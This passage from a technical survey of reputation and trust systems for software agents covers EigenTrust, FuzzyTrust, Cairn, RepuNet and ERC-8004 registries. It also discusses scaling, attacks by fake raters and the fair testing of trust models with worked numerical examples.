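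Secrecy is weak protection, however. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) compares the field to cryptography before it had formal proofs, because many systems are protected only by a secret algorithm, by staying out of high-stakes uses, or by outside information about who is malicious. He proposes a system with a proven guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions. A fuzzy rule base has no such guarantee, so its owner should add limits that still work when the attacker knows them. For South's fakes, the owner could use fuzzy rules to weigh each report but cap the fakes' combined weight at the 0.3 that flows through C.

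## Sharing reputation among large numbers of agents

The buyer can keep everything it knows about its three providers and three advisers in a short table. A market of 1,000 agents has 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 directed pairs, because A's trust in B is separate from B's trust in A. If each agent has dealt with 20 others (an illustrative figure), only about 2% of these pairs have direct evidence. If the market grows to 10,000 agents and each has still dealt with only 20, the share drops to about 0.2%. Agents in a large market therefore have to base nearly all their trust on reports.

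### Messages, computation and thin evidence

A buyer that asks everyone in the market of 1,000 agents about one provider sends 998 questions, although only about 20 agents will have an answer. If every agent does this once, the network carries almost a million questions. The computation needed to process the answers grows with the number of answers and fuzzy rules.

Faster machines can reduce both burdens, but a buyer that finds every report on a provider may still have only two or three to judge it by.

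### Where to keep the record

With a central record, such as eBay's feedback database, a buyer can look up any provider in a single request. But the whole market then depends on the operator, which can see, alter or lose every rating.

A distributed record divides the work among the agents. In a distributed hash table, a fixed formula determines which agent stores which record, so a buyer can work out where to look. In networks without such an index, agents can pass scores from neighbour to neighbour. Zhou and Hwang take this approach in *Gossip-based Reputation Aggregation for Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Networks*.

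*FR TRUST* (Javanmardi, Shojafar and colleagues, 2014) groups agents that offer similar services and gives each group a coordinator. In the paper's example, three agents rate a fourth at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 and send these scores to the coordinator, which combines them with fuzzy rules. This reduces the number of messages, but every member has to trust the coordinator, and the design doesn't specify how a group should elect one.

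Agents that judge others only from their own experience need no shared record. The negotiating agents in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* kept private scores and still identified the saboteur, but the same five agents met in 20 games. In a market of 1,000, an agent with private scores for 20 partners would know nothing about the other 979.

### EigenTrust's global score

In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina calculate a single score for each agent, which the whole network shares. They designed the algorithm to reduce the number of fake files in file-sharing networks. An agent's opinion counts for more if its own score is high.

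Suppose agents X, Y and Z trade with one another. Each agent subtracts its bad dealings with each partner from its good ones and sets any negative balance to zero. It then divides each balance by the sum of its balances, so its trust in its partners adds up to 1.

| Rater | Good and bad dealings | Balances | Trust given |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y: 8 and 2; Z: 3 and 1 | 6; 2 | Y: 0.75; Z: 0.25 |
| Y | X: 5 and 1; Z: 4 and 0 | 4; 4 | X: 0.5; Z: 0.5 |
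| Z | X: 6 and 1; Y: 1 and 3 | 5; 0 | X: 1; Y: 0 |

All three start with a score of 1/3. In each round, every agent passes its score on to the others in these proportions. If $c_{ji}$ is the trust that $j$ gives to $i$, the new score of $i$ is

$$t_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j c_{ji}\,t_j.$$

In the first round, X receives half of Y's third and all of Z's third, for a total of 0.5.

| Round | X | Y | Z |
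|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.422 | 0.328 | 0.25 |
| Final | 0.421 | 0.316 | 0.263 |

The final scores no longer change from round to round. In linear algebra, such a list of numbers is called an eigenvector, which gives the method its name. Each round takes one multiplication per pair with a positive balance, so a round in the market of 1,000 agents needs at most 20,000 multiplications rather than 999,000.

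Y scores higher than Z, although only 9 of its 14 dealings went well, compared with 7 of Z's 8. This is because Y did more business with X, the highest-scoring agent, and more dealings tend to produce larger balances. EigenTrust also treats Z's bad experience with Y as if the two had never met. Because all the scores add up to 1, the average score in a market of 1,000 agents is 0.001. The buyer can therefore use the scores to rank providers, but not as probabilities in its expected-gain formula.

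A closed group can exploit the method. If two agents give trust only to each other, they keep all the trust they receive, and over many rounds they collect all of the trust in the network. EigenTrust therefore reserves part of the total in each round for agents chosen in advance as trustworthy. If X is such an agent and receives 20%, the final scores become 0.49, 0.29 and 0.22. The scores depend on which agents someone chooses for this role.

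### FuzzyTrust

*Trusted P2P Transactions with Fuzzy Reputation Aggregation* (Song, Hwang and colleagues, 2005) uses fuzzy rules at two stages. In the first, each agent scores its trading partner. Buyers judge sellers by the quality of the goods and the delivery time, while sellers judge buyers by the method and time of payment. In one example, a seller's goods have a quality of 0.84 and a delivery time of 0.26. One rule gives a high score and another a medium one, and the centroid is 0.6.

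At the second stage, fuzzy rules decide how much each of these scores should count towards an agent's global reputation. The prototype uses five rules:

- If the amount is very high and the deal is new, the weight is very large.
- If the amount is very low or the deal is very old, the weight is small.
- If the rater's reputation is good and the amount is high, the weight is very large.
- If the rater's reputation is good and the amount is low, the weight is medium.
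- If the rater's reputation is bad, the weight is very small.

The global reputation is the weighted average of the scores. Since the weights depend on the raters' own reputations, the system repeats the calculation until the results settle.

To save messages, FuzzyTrust collects scores only from raters whose weight is above a threshold. In the worked example, four agents have dealt with Peer 2. Their weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the threshold is 0.7, so only the first two count. They rated Peer 2 at 0.9 and 0.7, which gives

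$$\frac{0.9\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.7}{0.9+0.8}=0.81.$$

The two excluded agents had given Peer 2 scores of 0.6 and 0.7, and including them would make its reputation 0.74. They had spent $10 and $15, while the other two had spent $99 and $399, so excluding small customers' scores can make a seller that neglects them look better than it is. In this example, Peer 2 also receives the scores about itself, which could let a dishonest agent alter them. Song and colleagues leave the secure storage of global reputations to future work.

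FuzzyTrust's design draws on more than 10,000 eBay pages collected in March 2005. A few "super users" carried out most of the trade. Some made over 10,000 transactions in three months, while small users made a few dozen in several years. The largest 30% of transactions accounted for 70% of the value. A system that treats everyone alike would therefore flood the busiest agents with queries, so FuzzyTrust sets a high threshold for them.

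The simulations followed these patterns in networks of 100 to 10,000 agents, 30% of them malicious. Song and colleagues compared FuzzyTrust with EigenTrust.

| | FuzzyTrust | EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious agents detected after four rounds | Over 99% | Slightly fewer |
| Average messages per agent, 1,000 agents | 17 | 73 |
| Standard deviation of messages per agent | 16 | 227 |
| Total messages, 10,000 agents | 180,000 | 580,000 |

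Both systems took about the same time to settle. FuzzyTrust's clearest advantage is that it sent fewer messages, and it also spread them much more evenly. But it sent fewer because it asked fewer raters, and a plain formula with the same threshold could have the same effect.

The detection rate is hard to interpret because Song and colleagues do not say how many honest agents the system flagged as malicious. A system that flagged every agent would detect 100% of the malicious ones. Song and colleagues also defined malicious agents as those that pay late or deliver badly, so the detection rate does not measure resistance to false reports.

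### Cairn's fading ratings

In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) describe Cairn, a central record they built for agents based on language models. An agent can look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Ratings run from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless). The rater also weights each rating, normally at 1 for direct use and 0.5 for inspection without use.

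Cairn adds the ratings to a Beta estimate and halves the weight of old evidence every three days. It then pulls the estimate $\mu$ towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. If $n$ is the remaining weight of all ratings, the published score is

$$c\mu+(1-c)\times 0.5, \qquad c=\frac{n}{n+3}.$$

The number $c$ is the confidence, which Cairn publishes with the score. A provider without ratings has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of 0. A single rating of 0 lowers the score only to 0.458.

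If North's ten customers all submitted full-weight ratings today, seven of 1 and three of 0, its score would be 0.63 with a confidence of 0.77. Nine days later, without new ratings, the score would fall to 0.52 and the confidence to 0.29. Cairn does not recommend anything with a confidence below 0.3, so it would stop recommending North. This rate of decay suits a web service that agents call all day, but a supplier with one order a month would always seem almost unknown.

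Chard and colleagues changed the 3 in the formula to 5 and simulated several kinds of bad behaviour. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 if the system catches every offender and accuses nobody else.

| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Always gives wrong answers | F1 of 1.00 when agents choose partners at random, 0.94 when they favour high scores, 0.07 when they exclude low scores |
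| Rates everyone else 0 | Few false accusations while slanderers are a clear minority, almost total failure near half |
| Praises its own group and slanders outsiders | Detection works only while the group is a minority |
| Answers correctly at first, then wrongly | Detection in 95% of cases, and in the rest after a longer run |

Excluding agents with low scores gives the worst detection because they receive no more work, so the evidence against them fades or never accumulates. Favouring agents with high scores without excluding anyone still provides a little new evidence about the others. With this approach, however, a known offender's score gradually drifts back towards 0.5, and the agent gets new customers and has to fail again before the system flags it again.

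The collapse near half occurs because Cairn, unlike TRAVOS, does not weight raters by their past accuracy. It limits the effect of each rating, but whoever submits the most ratings still determines the result.

Chard and colleagues also had a language model rate three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents' average ratings had almost no correlation with their upvotes (0.03), which suggests that popularity is a poor substitute for a quality rating. A second model's ratings correlated strongly with the first's (0.85), but this agreement does not prove that either model judged correctly.

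Searching the record by task can also miss tools with bad ratings. When agents described a task, Cairn listed the tool they had used among its first five results 72% of the time, but only 34% of the time if most of the tool's ratings were bad. A buyer should therefore look up a provider by name before ordering, since a provider missing from the search results may still have complaints against it.

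### Reputation and cooperation in RepuNet

A shared reputation can also change how agents behave. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* tested this with the RepuNet system and 20 agents based on GPT-4o mini. After each meeting, an agent describes its partner's reputation in a sentence and scores it from −1 to 1. It also assesses its own reputation and decides whether to keep the partner as a contact.

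The agents faced three situations in which selfish behaviour benefits an agent in the short run. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two agents does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The second was a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, one agent invested money and the other could break its promise to share the proceeds. The table shows final cooperation rates, averaged over five runs.

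| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| No gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip but no reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Reputation made a large difference and gossip a small one, probably because 20 agents can learn most of what they need from direct meetings. In a market of 1,000, agents would have to rely much more on gossip. In the energy-saving test, however, about 90% of the gossip was positive, so warnings about bad partners might spread slowly. Computation would also grow, because each meeting requires a language model to make at least three decisions for each of the two agents.

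### ERC-8004 as a shared registry

Cairn has one operator. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) instead proposes registries on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Agents from different organisations could use these registries to find and assess one another. An identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a description of the agent's services. A reputation registry collects feedback, and a validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work.

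In the first draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the ledger recorded only permission to give feedback, and clients kept the ratings elsewhere. A later draft puts a score from 0 to 100 on the ledger and requires the rated agent to authorise each client in advance. Clients can revoke feedback but not erase it. The later draft warns that fake identities can distort an average over all clients, and it leaves more complex scoring to outside services.

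The version in use since January 2026 has looser rules. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate it without authorisation or proof of a deal, and can submit almost any number as the score. The researchers collected all registrations and feedback on three blockchains until 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
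|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers with signs of coordination | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing these reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Several reviewers' accounts received their first money from the same source, which is a sign of coordination but not proof, since unrelated customers of one exchange or platform might also share a source. The registry also seems weak because at least 98.7% of the feedback on each chain included neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task.

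The numbers are not comparable either. Under the label "review", some clients used a scale from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, while some feedback recorded an agent's revenue in dollars. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Even if the registry limited ratings to 100, one more perfect rating would lift the median agent above 90. Submitting a rating cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

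Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, a limit on each reviewer's influence, and feedback tied to a verifiable deal. Until these measures are adopted, a buyer should count only evidence-backed reports from reviewers it has reason to believe, and very few reports currently qualify.

Use also lags far behind registration. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that about 95% of the agents registered on Ethereum by 9 June 2026 had no recorded client, and only 35 had more than four. These figures exclude deals made outside the blockchain. In October, *AgentValve* (2026) still described ERC-8004 as a proposed standard.

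### Crowding onto the best provider

When many buyers share the same reputation scores, they can overload the provider with the highest score. Suppose North can handle 60 orders a day, and 100 buyers who each place one order a day see a score of 0.667 for North and 0.618 for South. If they all choose North, it delivers 40 orders late. Its score then falls below South's, the buyers all move to South, and South becomes overloaded too.

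*Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) describes the reputation damage problem. In its simulations, honest providers gained reputation until they attracted too much work, lost it as their deliveries ran late, and then gained it again. Their scores partly reflected the buyers' choices rather than their own behaviour.

One remedy is for buyers to choose providers at random in proportion to their scores, which would send North about 52 of the 100 orders. Another is to consider capacity. Huang's *A Peer-to-Peer Reputation Evaluation System* uses fuzzy rules that combine the requester's reputation with the provider's available bandwidth, so that a popular provider does not have to serve everyone. Buyers could also record, with each rating, how busy the provider was, and discount lateness caused by a rush.

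### Moving a reputation to another task or platform

An agent that works on several platforms builds a separate reputation on each. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes its developer's own agent, which is on three blockchains with three identities, three scores and no proof on the ledgers that the identities belong to the same agent. A signature from each identity could establish the link. But if the agent decides which identities to link, it can leave out those with bad records.

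A linked record still shouldn't get full weight. If South had 90 good dealings out of 100 on another platform, the buyer might count each of the 100 as a tenth of one of its own dealings. That adds 9 good dealings and 1 bad one, and the Beta estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.833. The right weight depends on how well scores on one platform predict results on the other. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the scores of agents registered on more than one of their three blockchains, so the weight for those scores should be close to zero.

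An agent's reputation in one task may not apply to another, even on the same platform. RepuNet stores the situation and the agent's role with each reputation, so an agent with a good record as an investor is not automatically trusted as a borrower.

### Replaced models and copied agents

A provider's name can stay the same when its software or owner changes. In the *ERC-8004* discussion forum, an AI developer objected that an agent's registered identity does not include the language model it uses, even though a different model may behave very differently. The standard also lets an owner transfer an identity, along with its feedback, to someone else.

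Another participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion proposed tying evidence to both the agent's number and a measurement of its running code. The buyer could then give old evidence less weight when the code changes, instead of deleting it or counting it in full. If North switches models and the buyer keeps 30% of North's record, the Beta estimate falls only from 0.667 to 0.62, but the uncertainty in Jøsang's formula rises from 0.167 to 0.4. Measuring North's own code would not reveal a change in a model North rents from another company, so the contract should require North to announce such changes.

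Agents with different names may be copies of the same program. Xiong and colleagues found usable descriptions for 98,702 registered agents, but these contained only 14,530 different texts, and the 50 most common covered 77% of the agents. If 50 copies of a program have two transactions each, every copy looks almost untested, even though buyers have used the program 100 times. Keeping separate records for the program and each owner would make use of all 100 transactions without assuming that the owners are equally honest.

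Agents that run the same program also share its flaws. If North and a backup provider each fail 10% of the time independently, both fail in 1% of cases. If they are copies with the same flaw, both may fail in 10%. The buyer should therefore choose a backup built on a different program, even if its score is slightly lower.

### Keeping ratings private

A public rating reveals who bought from whom and when, so a competitor could use many ratings to map a company's suppliers. If the ratings are on a blockchain, the company cannot delete them later. A registry that publishes only averages hides these details, but it also prevents buyers from weighting each adviser's ratings by credibility.

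One reply to OB-David suggests using cryptography to verify interactions while keeping their details private. For example, a reviewer could prove that it paid South without disclosing its own name or the amount. If the reviewer uses the same pseudonym for all its reviews, the buyer can still check how accurate its earlier reports were. But a competitor may be able to guess the reviewer's identity from a long list of purchases under one pseudonym.

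## Testing whether a trust system works

The owner of a buying agent has to decide whether to let it spend money based on a trust value. No single measurement is enough to decide this, because a trust system can do well on one and badly on another.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Average distance between the estimate and the true chance of success | Reading a fuzzy output as a probability without calibrating it |
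| Ranking | Share of provider pairs in the right order | Ignoring differences in price |
| Gain | Value received minus price, compared with always choosing the best provider | Crediting the trust model for a good decision rule |
| Recovery | Dealings needed after a provider changes until the buyer chooses well again | Testing only one large, lasting change |
| Loss under attack | Gain without the attack minus gain with it | Reporting only the average buyer |
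| Cost | Messages, computing time, failed trial orders and the owner's work on the rules | Leaving out the owner's work |

The owner cares about the gain, and the other measures help explain it. But a better estimate does not always bring a higher gain. Suppose North succeeds in 70% of its deliveries and South in 50%. A success is worth 20, and North charges 10 and South 8. The true expected gains are then 4 from North and 2 from South. Three models estimate the chances of success as follows.

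| Model | North | South | Average error | Calculated gains | Choice | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 8 and 6 | North | 4 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.035 | 4.4 and 3 | North | 4 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 3 and 3.4 | South | 2 |

Replacing model 1 with model 2 cuts the average error by more than 80% without changing the order. Model 3 is also much more accurate than model 1 and correctly ranks North as more reliable, but relying on it costs the buyer 2 per order. At these prices, the buyer should choose North if its chance of success is more than 0.1 above South's. Model 3's estimate of the difference is only 0.08, so the buyer chooses South. Model 1 makes the same large error for both providers, so the errors cancel out in the comparison. If South were the only candidate and charged 13, the error would not cancel out, and a buyer using model 1 would accept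 a deal that loses 3 on average.

### The ART testbed

Designers of trust models usually test them in simulations they build themselves. Jelenc, Hermoso and colleagues (2013) note in *Decision making matters* that the designers' own model often performs best, because they build the simulation to bring out its strengths. A shared test environment, or testbed, puts everyone's models through the same trials.

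The best-known testbed for trust systems is Agent Reputation and Trust (ART), which researchers used for international competitions in 2006, 2007 and 2008. Its agents are art appraisers. Clients bring them paintings from several eras and pay 100 for each appraisal. Every agent knows some eras better than others, so an agent can ask another how certain it is about an era, then pay 10 for its opinion. It can also pay 1 for a report on a third agent's expertise. Agents don't have to answer truthfully. Those whose appraisals are close to the paintings' true values get more clients, and the agent with the most money at the end wins.

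The game rewards business sense as well as good judgement of others. Carbo and Molina-Lopez, who entered the fuzzy model AFRAS in 2006, had to add rules for decisions that the model does not cover, such as how many opinions to buy and how much to spend on the opinions their agent sold. The winner, an agent called IAM from the University of Southampton, never bought reports on other agents, so it won without using reputation. According to Jelenc and colleagues, the testbed's designers observed that the most successful competitors had concentrated on how to invest their earnings.

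Fuzzy models were also at a disadvantage because agents in ART exchange single numbers between 0 and 1. AFRAS could not send or receive its trapezium-shaped fuzzy sets, so its designers turned each incoming number into a very thin triangle. AFRAS finished twelfth of 17 with 92,796, 30% less than IAM's 132,321. SPARTAN, from the University of Girona, used fuzzy filters to assess variation. Its designers described it in the same journal issue as *Analysis of the Agent Reputation and Trust Testbed*, by Gómez Martínez, Sabater Mir and colleagues.

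Carbo and Molina-Lopez then tested whether AFRAS had lost because of its trust model or its business rules. They doubled the number of eras to 10, cut each agent's initial paintings from 20 to 5, and raised the price of an opinion from 10 to 50, so that cheap reports on other agents became more useful. In 50 games, AFRAS and IAM could buy opinions but did not sell any. Of the eight other agents, four gave excellent opinions and four gave poor ones, and all eight reported honestly on one another.

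IAM earned 2,392 on average and AFRAS 1,636. Carbo and Molina-Lopez report this gap as 28%, slightly smaller than in the competition, but their averages give 32%. AFRAS therefore came no closer to IAM when neither agent could profit from selling opinions, even though AFRAS's designers had chosen the settings.

The same settings were used to compare AFRAS with its non-fuzzy copy. Earnings varied so much between games that an experimenter would need more than 800 games with each version, instead of the 50 used, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference as small as the measured 108.

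### The Alpha Testbed

Jelenc and colleagues built the Alpha Testbed to separate trust estimates from the decisions an agent makes with them. Only one agent, called Alpha, uses the model under test. The testbed gives every other agent a hidden capability between 0 and 1 and draws the results of Alpha's dealings with that agent from a bell curve around that value. The other agents' opinions come from similar curves, and liars distort theirs by a fixed formula, for instance reporting 0.8 instead of 0.2.

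If a model has no decision rule of its own, the testbed can choose Alpha's partners. All models then receive identical evidence, and the testbed scores only how well they rank the providers. With $n$ providers, of which $C$ pairs are in the right order and $D$ pairs in the wrong order, the accuracy is

$$\frac12+\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)}.$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed ranking scores 0, and a model that gives every agent the same trust rating scores 0.5. The formula uses only the order of the ratings, so it also works for verbal labels. If three providers have capabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a model rates them "average", "bad" and "good", two of the three pairs are in the right order, so the model scores 0.67.

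For models with a decision rule, the testbed also measures utility, which is the total capability of the partners Alpha chose divided by the total if it had chosen the best provider every time.

Jelenc and colleagues paired five trust models, none of them fuzzy, with two decision rules. The models were the Beta estimate, TRAVOS, EigenTrust, one by Yu, Singh and Sycara that halves an adviser's credibility after a wrong opinion, and one by Abdul-Rahman and Hailes that uses four verbal grades with sharp borders. Depending on the rule, Alpha either always chose the most trusted provider or chose at random, with chances proportional to trust. Each run had 100 providers of fixed capability and lasted 500 rounds, and the results are averages over 30 runs.

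| Model | Accuracy, most trusted | Utility, most trusted | Accuracy, proportional | Utility, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Singh and Sycara | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Abdul-Rahman and Hailes | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Beta estimate | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| TRAVOS | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| EigenTrust | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

EigenTrust had the highest utility under proportional choice and the lowest under the other decision rule. It cannot rank providers with a capability below 0.5, but it gives them almost no trust, so proportional choice hardly ever picks them. The Beta estimates ranked providers almost correctly but clustered around 0.5, so proportional choice picked bad providers almost as often as good ones.

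A fuzzy system with the triangles from the earlier worked example would have a similar problem. Its centroid always lies between 0.17 and 0.83, so the worst possible provider would still get a fifth as many orders as the best.

Settings mattered as much as the choice of model. TRAVOS needs a cutoff between good and bad dealings, which was set to 0.5 in the table. When Alpha always chose the most trusted provider, TRAVOS had a utility of 0.65 with a cutoff of 0.25 and 0.96, the highest in the experiment, with a cutoff of 0.75. A designer who compares a new model with TRAVOS can make TRAVOS look weak or strong by moving the cutoff.

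The simulated world also suited some models better than others. More capable providers were more likely to give honest opinions, an assumption built into the Beta system and EigenTrust, which weight an adviser's opinion by its quality as a provider.

Many fuzzy models do not fit the Alpha Testbed as it stands. The testbed gives each transaction a single result, so it cannot test how REGRET combines price, delivery and quality. Testing REGRET's fuzzy rules for witnesses would also require adding a simulated map of who cooperates with whom.

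### Fuzzy models against their rivals

Most evidence on whether fuzzy methods do better than others therefore comes from their designers. In *Trust Management Through Fuzzy Reputation*, Carbó Rubiera, Molina and Dávila Muro (2003) simulated a market of merchants, buyers and recommenders that shared recommendations but also competed. They compared how well AFRAS predicted with how well eBay, Bizrate, SPORAS and REGRET did as merchants changed their behaviour to different degrees.

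Merchants whose conduct changes give AFRAS, which forgets old ratings quickly, an advantage over eBay's method. As Gaur and colleagues describe it, eBay subtracts the negative ratings from the positive ones, counting each customer once. A merchant with 500 satisfied customers that then cheats 100 new ones still scores 400. Any method that forgets old ratings, fuzzy or not, should beat this. The same reservation applies to *A fuzzy logic based reputation system for E-markets*, which reports better performance than eBay's system. REGRET is a stronger system to compare against, but it also uses fuzzy rules, so a comparison with it cannot show whether fuzzy methods are better than non-fuzzy ones.

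Meziane and Nefti compared their fuzzy ratings of two online shops with two simpler scores from Meziane's earlier work. One was a weighted sum, for which they set each item's weight themselves at 0, 0.5 or 1. It came within 0.025 of the fuzzy value for both shops. They attribute this to experts having chosen both the weights and the fuzzy rules, and they conclude that the fuzzy model makes the weighted sum unnecessary. But the close agreement is a better argument for using the sum, because it needs only twelve weights, while the fuzzy model has 129 combinations to cover.

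The table adds the other direct comparisons.

| Comparison | Result for the fuzzy method | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| AFRAS and SPORAS | Faster reaction to a drop in quality | The one change was large and permanent |
| AFRAS and its non-fuzzy copy | No significant difference | Too few games to detect a small one |
| AFRAS and IAM | 32% lower earnings | Business rules still affected the result |
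| FuzzyTrust and EigenTrust | Fewer messages | It asked fewer raters, which needs no fuzzy rules |
| Liu and colleagues' model and Weng's | Less damage from unfair ratings | The attackers were not targeting it |
| Semenova and colleagues' model and a weighted sum (2026) | No better than guessing | The weighted sum was no better either |

*Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Babashov and Gini, 2026) compares how five trust mechanisms, none of them fuzzy, perform against opponents that may deceive. One mechanism resembles TRAVOS, and another uses Bayes' rule to infer what type of opponent the agent faces.

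In every comparison of a fuzzy method described here, except the ART competition, the method's own designers chose its rivals. In the ART competition, the other teams entered and tuned their own agents, and the fuzzy agent came twelfth.

### A fair test

A fair test would start by giving every model the same record of dealings and opinions. The file-sharing simulator P2P-Sim shows how a test can go wrong without this. Its malicious members use the model under test to find the worst sources of files, then spread those files further. So, as Jelenc and colleagues point out, a model that is bad at recognising bad partners faces weaker attackers. After this comparison, each model should also choose its own partners under several decision rules, because its choices determine what it learns.

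A fuzzy trust system should be compared with a plain score, a Beta estimate with a forgetting factor, and a non-fuzzy formula that uses the same inputs. The tester could try, say, 200 settings for each model on one set of simulated markets, then compare the best versions on new markets. Someone other than the fuzzy system's designer should choose the new markets and include some that break the system's assumptions.

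For the fuzzy system, the tester should also shift the membership functions by a fixed amount and count how many choices change. The table shows the effect of moving the peak of "medium" for both inputs, using Adviser A's report on South, which has an opinion of 0.7 and a credibility of 0.6. The weighted average of the four rules is treated as a probability, and North's expected gain stays at 3.3.

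| Peak of "medium" | Trust in South | Expected gain from South | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.588 | 3.8 | South |
| 0.50 | 0.571 | 3.4 | South |
| 0.55 | 0.545 | 2.9 | North |

Switching one order between two close candidates does little harm. But if shifting a boundary by 0.05 noticeably lowers the average gain over thousands of orders, the system needs more precise boundaries than most owners could give.

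Removing the rules one at a time shows which ones matter. With the peak at 0.5, South's trust falls from 0.571 to 0.5 without the rule for high opinion and high credibility, and rises to 0.625 without the rule for two medium inputs. If removing a rule never changes a choice, the owner can probably delete it, unless it protects against a rare attack that the test did not include.

A test should assume that attackers know how the trust model works. For each model, a search program could look for the most damaging way to use 20 fake advisers, and the tester would report the worst loss the program finds. Using one fixed attack against every model is less fair, since it may happen to hit the weak point of only one.

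The search should also cover timing. A seller may cheat many buyers before the first bad rating appears, which Gaur and colleagues call reputation lag. It may also cheat on one large sale and leave for good. TREET, a simulated marketplace by Kerr and Cohen, includes reputation lag by telling buyers only after a delay that they were cheated. Gaur and colleagues' comparison lists which attacks REGRET, TRAVOS and other systems are supposed to resist, but it does not measure how much a buyer would lose in an attack.

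### From simulation to live orders

In a simulation, the tester knows every provider's true quality and can therefore check whether a program works as intended, how much harm its errors cause under stated conditions, and how the number of messages grows with the market. A simulation can also disprove the claim that a model is safe everywhere, since one realistic market in which the model fails is enough.

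A simulation cannot show how many advisers lie in a real market or how often providers change. It is also weak evidence about how providers will respond to ratings. Providers in the Alpha Testbed never respond to them. This keeps conditions equal for all models but leaves out one of the main purposes of reputation, which is to make cheating unprofitable.

Records of past orders show how real buyers and sellers behaved. Zacharia and Maes (2000), in *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms*, tested SPORAS on data from eBay and Amazon users as well as in simulations. A tester can give a model the first months of such a record and score its predictions for the rest. But the record contains results only for orders that buyers placed, so if the model would have chosen a different seller, the tester can't know what that seller would have delivered.

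Ratings also depend on the rules for giving them. In May 2007, eBay began letting buyers rate sellers anonymously on four additional criteria, a change that Klein and others studied. Buyers who fear retaliation can be more honest when they rate anonymously, so a model tuned on older ratings may misjudge sellers under the new rules.

The owner needs live orders to find out whether a new system chooses better than the current one. The new system can first run in the background and record what it would have chosen. The owner can then let it choose for a random half of the small orders, while the current system chooses for the other half. If the current system succeeds in 70% of orders, the owner needs about 1,250 orders with each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. At ten orders a week, this would take almost five years.

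A large marketplace could collect that many orders much faster. The Universidad Carlos III de Madrid (UC3M), where Carbo and Molina worked on AFRAS, is looking for companies to license or help develop the fuzzy reputation model described in its *Modelo de gestión de la reputación electrónica entre agentes inteligentes*. With such a partner, researchers could also study questions that need more than a short trial, such as whether owners still understand their rules after a year of changes and whether attackers have found ways around them.
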